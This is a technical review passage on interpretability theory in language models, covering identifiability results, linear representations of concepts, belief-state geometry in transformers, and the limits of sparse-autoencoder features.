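Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, asked what two models must share if they make identical predictions for every text. They started from a result by Roeder and colleagues, which assumes a "diversity condition" that the context vectors span all d dimensions and so do the differences between token vectors. If two models have the same d and one of them meets this condition, multiplying one model's context vectors by an invertible matrix B gives the other's, and multiplying its differences between token vectors by the inverse transpose of B gives the other's. The models can then differ only by this transformation and by a constant vector added to all token vectors, whose effect cancels in the softmax.

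Without the condition, models that make the same predictions can differ more. If all token vectors in a three-dimensional model lie in one plane through the origin, the part of the context vector perpendicular to that plane never affects a prediction. One model could set that part to zero, and another could set it to any nonlinear function of the text. Marconato and colleagues proved that two models make the same predictions exactly when invertible linear maps connect the parts of their vectors that affect the scores. This holds even if the models have different numbers of dimensions.

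Marconato and colleagues then considered which linear properties carry over from one model to another. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" when the question "Is the text written in English?" follows a text. A linear probe might already be able to read the relative probabilities of these answers from the context vector of the text without the question. They proved that, under suitable conditions on the relevant subspaces, either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do.

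The familiar parallel between "easy" and "easiest" and between "lucky" and "luckiest" also reflects the predictions. The two difference vectors are parallel, within the part of the space that affects the scores, exactly when some constant β satisfies

ln [p(easy)/p(easiest)] = β ln [p(lucky)/p(luckiest)]

after every text. Outside that part of the space, the vectors need not be parallel.

These theorems are about linearity, not monosemanticity. A probe that detects English in one model has a counterpart in every equivalent model, but the angle between its direction and other features' directions can change. The theorems also don't require a property to be meaningful, since the same parallels could hold between strings of random characters. Marconato and colleagues explain why models could share linear properties, but leave open why those properties arise.

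They also point out that researchers often see parallel vectors in plots of the whole space, although the theorem guarantees them only in part of it. Large distortions in the unused part would dominate such plots, so either the diversity condition holds in these models or training favours solutions with small distortions.

A more serious limit is that the theorems require exactly equal predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with very similar predictions but very different, nonlinearly related representations. Large differences in scores can have little effect on the loss. If a token's true probability is one in a million and a model lowers it to one in a trillion, its score relative to the other tokens falls by almost 14, but the average loss rises by only about 0.00001. Two trained models with nearly optimal losses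 therefore need not have nearly equivalent representations.

### How concepts could become directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) makes assumptions about the text itself to explain where linear properties come from. In the paper's model, n binary concepts determine the next token, and every token corresponds to a different combination of values. A context settles some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open, so "king" and "queen" are both possible.

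Their first explanation follows from the softmax formula, which gives

ln [p(king)/p(queen)] = h · (u_king − u_queen).

Suppose this quantity is the same for "man" and "woman" and doesn't vary between contexts that leave gender open. The two difference vectors then have the same inner product with every such context vector, so they are identical within the space these context vectors span. Independent concepts meet this condition, but real concepts often depend on each other.

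The second explanation comes from gradient descent. Some contexts settle the gender, so a token with the wrong gender should have probability zero. A softmax can approach zero only by making the difference between two scores ever larger. Jiang and colleagues studied this part of the training problem in isolation, with two context vectors, w₁ and w₀, held fixed. The difference vector v for a pair of tokens must have a large positive inner product with w₁ and a large negative one with w₀. Gradient descent turns v towards the direction that separates w₁ from w₀ by the widest margin. That direction depends on the context vectors but not on the pair of tokens, so the difference vectors for king/queen and man/woman become parallel.

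Jiang and colleagues proved a similar result for context and token vectors trained together, provided that the relevant vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. Each concept's direction among the context vectors then also aligns with its direction among the token vectors. They show that if these directions align and the language model has learned the right probabilities, concepts that are unconnected in the paper's model of the data have perpendicular directions.

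In simulations with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions, the difference vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, difference vectors for the same concept also tended to align, though less closely. Those for different concepts were almost perpendicular, but this is weak evidence for the theory because even random concepts can have nearly perpendicular directions in high-dimensional spaces, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* notes.

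These are the theorems about the last layer that come closest to describing monosemantic features. They give conditions under which a concept has one direction, perpendicular to the directions of unrelated concepts. But the theory takes the concepts as given, and the main simulations have enough dimensions to avoid superposition. Even in the ideal case, the directions need not line up with coordinate axes.

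### Log probabilities of concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that each token reveals every concept. In their model, discrete concepts with any pattern of dependence generate both the context and the next token. They conclude that the context vector for a text x is approximately

h ≈ A · (list of ln p(c | x)) + b,

where the list has one entry for every possible combination c of concept values. Here A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. With 20 binary concepts, the list has more than a million entries.

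The result depends on several conditions:

- The model has learned the true next-token probabilities.
- The differences between token vectors span all d dimensions.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- For a set of reference tokens, replacing one with another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts.

The conditions are in tension, because the reference tokens must have varied vectors but carry little information about the concepts beyond what the context already reveals.

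If two texts differ only in one binary concept, the formula implies that the difference between their context vectors lies along a fixed direction. This would explain why linear probes and interventions along directions can both work. Liu and colleagues tested this with word pairs for 27 concepts in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. They trained a classifier for each concept and compared its weights with the average difference between the paired words. Each classifier's weights mostly matched the average difference for its own concept and not those for the other concepts. Some agreement would be likely even if the theory were wrong, because the classifiers were trained on the same pairs.

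The formula has the form h = Az, with a list of log probabilities in place of a sparse list of features. Suppose the combinations "French question", "French statement", "English question" and "English statement" have probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Their logarithms are −0.03, −4.61, −4.61 and −4.61. In the theorem, adding the same number to every entry doesn't change h, so this list is equivalent to 4.57, 0, 0, 0. The new list is sparse, but its one active entry stands for the combination "French question" rather than for French or for questions. If the three unlikely combinations had different probabilities, the list wouldn't even be sparse. The theorem therefore yields linear representations but no list of monosemantic features.

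Liu and colleagues also trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the last layers of three Pythia models. For each concept, they looked for the dictionary element whose activity best matched the probability given by a supervised classifier. The average correlation was below 0.8 for every kind of autoencoder, so a concept that a linear classifier can detect need not have a dictionary element that tracks it equally well.

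### Belief states

A different approach starts with data whose hidden structure researchers know completely. A hidden Markov process moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state, so the best possible prediction requires a probability for each state, called a belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and the next token is x, the new one is

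η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾𝟏).

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting x. Multiplying by 𝟏, a column of ones, adds up the results so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* with a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. Its three states correspond to whether the next token is 0, 1 or random.

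| Tokens seen | Probability that the process is about to emit 0 | … about to emit 1 | … about to emit a random bit | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ |
| 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it. That later token is certain to be 0 after "0, 1" but has a ¼ chance of being 0 after "1, 0". A model that treated the two cases alike would predict later tokens less well. The data therefore determine which distinctions an optimal predictor has to make, including those that don't affect its prediction of the next token.

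Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process that has three hidden states and whose belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the 64-dimensional final residual stream to the belief states reproduced the fractal closely. When they shuffled which belief state was paired with which text before fitting the map, the fractal disappeared. For a second process, with 36 belief states, a linear map recovered the belief states well from all layers together but not from any single layer.

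Optimal prediction requires the information in a belief state but not a linear representation of it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so something other than optimal prediction must explain why the trained models represent them linearly.

The coordinates of a belief state are probabilities, whereas Liu and colleagues' formula uses logarithms of probabilities. The values 0.01 and 0.0001 are close together as probabilities but far apart as logarithms. A layer with enough dimensions could hold both representations. Shai and colleagues don't equate belief states with features, because one belief state can involve several features and one feature can occur in several belief states. Their results show linear representations of a whole probability distribution rather than monosemantic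 units.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to monosemanticity in the broader sense that allows subspaces. It combines five independent hidden processes, each of which needs two dimensions for its belief state. Every token encoded the output of all five, but this wasn't visible in the token's label. Tracking every joint combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately takes only 10.

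Tracking the processes separately provably loses no information if they stay independent given the tokens. Transformers with four layers and a width of 120 learned this solution. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in their activations, and each process had its own roughly two-dimensional subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. Transformers with a width of 480, which had room for the joint solution, gave similar results.

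Each subspace is nearly monosemantic because its state depends on only one process. Single directions inside it are not, because nearby belief states have similar vectors and the activity is spread over the whole subspace. A sparse autoencoder that looks for rarely active directions would be a poor match for this structure. The experiments used far more dimensions than needed, so they don't show what happens under superposition.

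### Unknown features

Researchers studying natural text, unlike the designers of a toy model, don't know the text's features or how often each occurs, so they can't calculate the best arrangement. Belief states don't remove this problem, since many hidden processes can generate the same text. A smallest such process exists in principle, but Shai and colleagues expect that its belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has. A model would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict which distinctions it would drop.

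The right features may also depend on how much detail one wants. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) compare dictionary size to the resolution of a physical theory, because elements split in larger dictionaries much as finer measurements separate quantities that had looked the same. They expect several valid ways to simplify a network, not one canonical way. This is a research proposal, and nobody has yet turned it into a theorem about language models.

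Prieto and colleagues replaced independent features with the real correlations between words, but they still chose words as the features. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) kept more of the complexity of language and controlled only one hidden variable. Gemma-2-2B generated ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea added one of eight unrelated dictionary directions to its activations at each token. From one token to the next, the active direction stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring.

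Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on this text alone. A linear map from its activations explained 49% of the variance in the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated. The map identified the current direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. A second transformer was trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, and a linear map from its activations explained 41% of the variance on the same test. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current direction, and a smaller part came from information about the ring.

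The eight directions were unrelated in Gemma, but in the new transformer they partly formed a ring. Jerpelea averaged the new transformer's activations only over tokens before the first switch, to avoid traces of earlier directions. A ring in the correct order explained 38% of the variance between the eight averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The statistics of fairly natural text can therefore shape the geometry of concepts. But the experiment provides the right answer for only one variable, and the features of the rest of the text are still unknown.

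### Prediction through many layers

The toy model has a separate target for each feature, and its loss weights each feature's error by a fixed importance vᵢ. A language model's loss depends only on the probability of the next token, so an error in a feature matters only if it changes that probability, and how much it does so varies from text to text.

Consider a context in which only two tokens are possible, and a well-trained model gives one of them the correct probability p. A small error e in the difference between their scores raises the average loss by about

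½ p(1 − p)e².

The same error raises the loss 25 times as much when p is 0.5 as when p is 0.99, so a feature has no single importance in such a model. Errors in two features can also cancel or reinforce each other if both features affect the same scores. In earlier layers, an error's effect on the loss also depends on how later layers process it.

The theorems of Marconato, Liu and Jiang use the real softmax but describe only the vectors that enter it. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in middle layers. In Othello-GPT, for example, a linear probe identified the player's and the opponent's pieces with 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. In a 28-layer language model, probes and interventions for properties such as truthfulness worked best at the fifteenth layer. The survey lists the reason for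 this difference between theory and experiment as an open problem.

Belief states may partly explain this. Information that matters only for later tokens can disappear before the last layer without affecting the next prediction, as in the process with 36 belief states. In their 2026 experiments, Shai and colleagues relax the toy assumption more directly. They train several layers on next-token prediction and can still predict the geometry of the activations, but only because they know the hidden processes exactly.

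### Attention and normalisation

The toy model also simplifies by storing one vector at a time and adding up its features. In a transformer, an attention block compares vectors from different positions to get a score for each position it copies from. A softmax converts these scores into shares that add up to 1, which set how much the block copies from each position. If two earlier positions have equal scores, the block copies half of each. If the first position's score then rises by 2, its share becomes 88% and the other's falls to 12%. A feature at the second position now contributes about a quarter of what it did before, although nothing at that position has changed.

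Normalisation creates interference even between perpendicular features. Suppose features 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the model rescales each activation vector to length 1. When feature 1 has the value 1 and feature 2 is inactive, the reading of feature 1 is 1. If feature 2 instead has the value 2, the original vector has length √5, and the reading of feature 1 falls to about 0.45. The capacity formula doesn't account for this effect and gives both features a capacity of 1.

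For data from hidden Markov processes, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within the space of belief states, which researchers can calculate, to build up the required geometry. In the first experiment, in 2024, Shai and colleagues also found the belief states both before and after the final normalisation, with a slightly better linear fit afterwards. Both results depend on small, known processes, and no comparable theory predicts how attention and normalisation would affect millions of overlapping features.

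### The optimum and the result of training

Researchers trained toy networks a thousand times and kept the best result, but they can't do that with a large language model. A theorem about the model with the lowest loss may therefore not describe the model that training produces.

The symmetry between context and token vectors is enough to make the problem non-convex, so the loss between two solutions can be higher than at either of them. In one dimension, a context value and a token value of 1 give a score of 1, and so do two values of −1. Halfway between these solutions, both values and the score are 0. Gradient descent may still reach a good solution, but convexity can't guarantee it. This is why Jiang and colleagues analyse only part of the training problem.

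Some theorems show that very wide networks reach a low loss, but these results rely on "lazy" training, in which the network's internal features hardly change. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that such a theorem may explain convergence without explaining how a network learns features.

In 2026 experiments, Shai and colleagues showed how training can depart from the optimum. They replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the five processes separately lost information. The transformers still moved to the solution with about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, their representations later spread into more dimensions and their predictions improved, but when it was weak, the transformers kept the simpler solution throughout training. A theory based only on the lowest loss would not predict this preference for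 separate subspaces. Training may therefore sometimes make representations easier to interpret than the optimum requires, but nobody has shown this for the features of natural text.

### Meaning and later use

The toy network's only task is to return each feature, so storing a feature is almost the same as using it. A language model, however, can store a feature without using it. A unit's meaning may also depend on later weights, as Smith's study of grammatical number suggested, and a theorem about one layer doesn't cover those weights.

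*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* proposes stating the two claims separately, each for a specified model, place in the model, feature and set of texts. The first claim is that a linear function of the activations gives the feature's value to within a stated error. The second is that a specified change to the activations changes the model's output in the way a different value of the feature would.

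This definition makes claims about a single feature testable, though it doesn't supply a list of features to test. The 2024 belief-state experiments by Shai and colleagues support only the first claim, since they did not test whether the transformers update their predictions using the belief states they represent.
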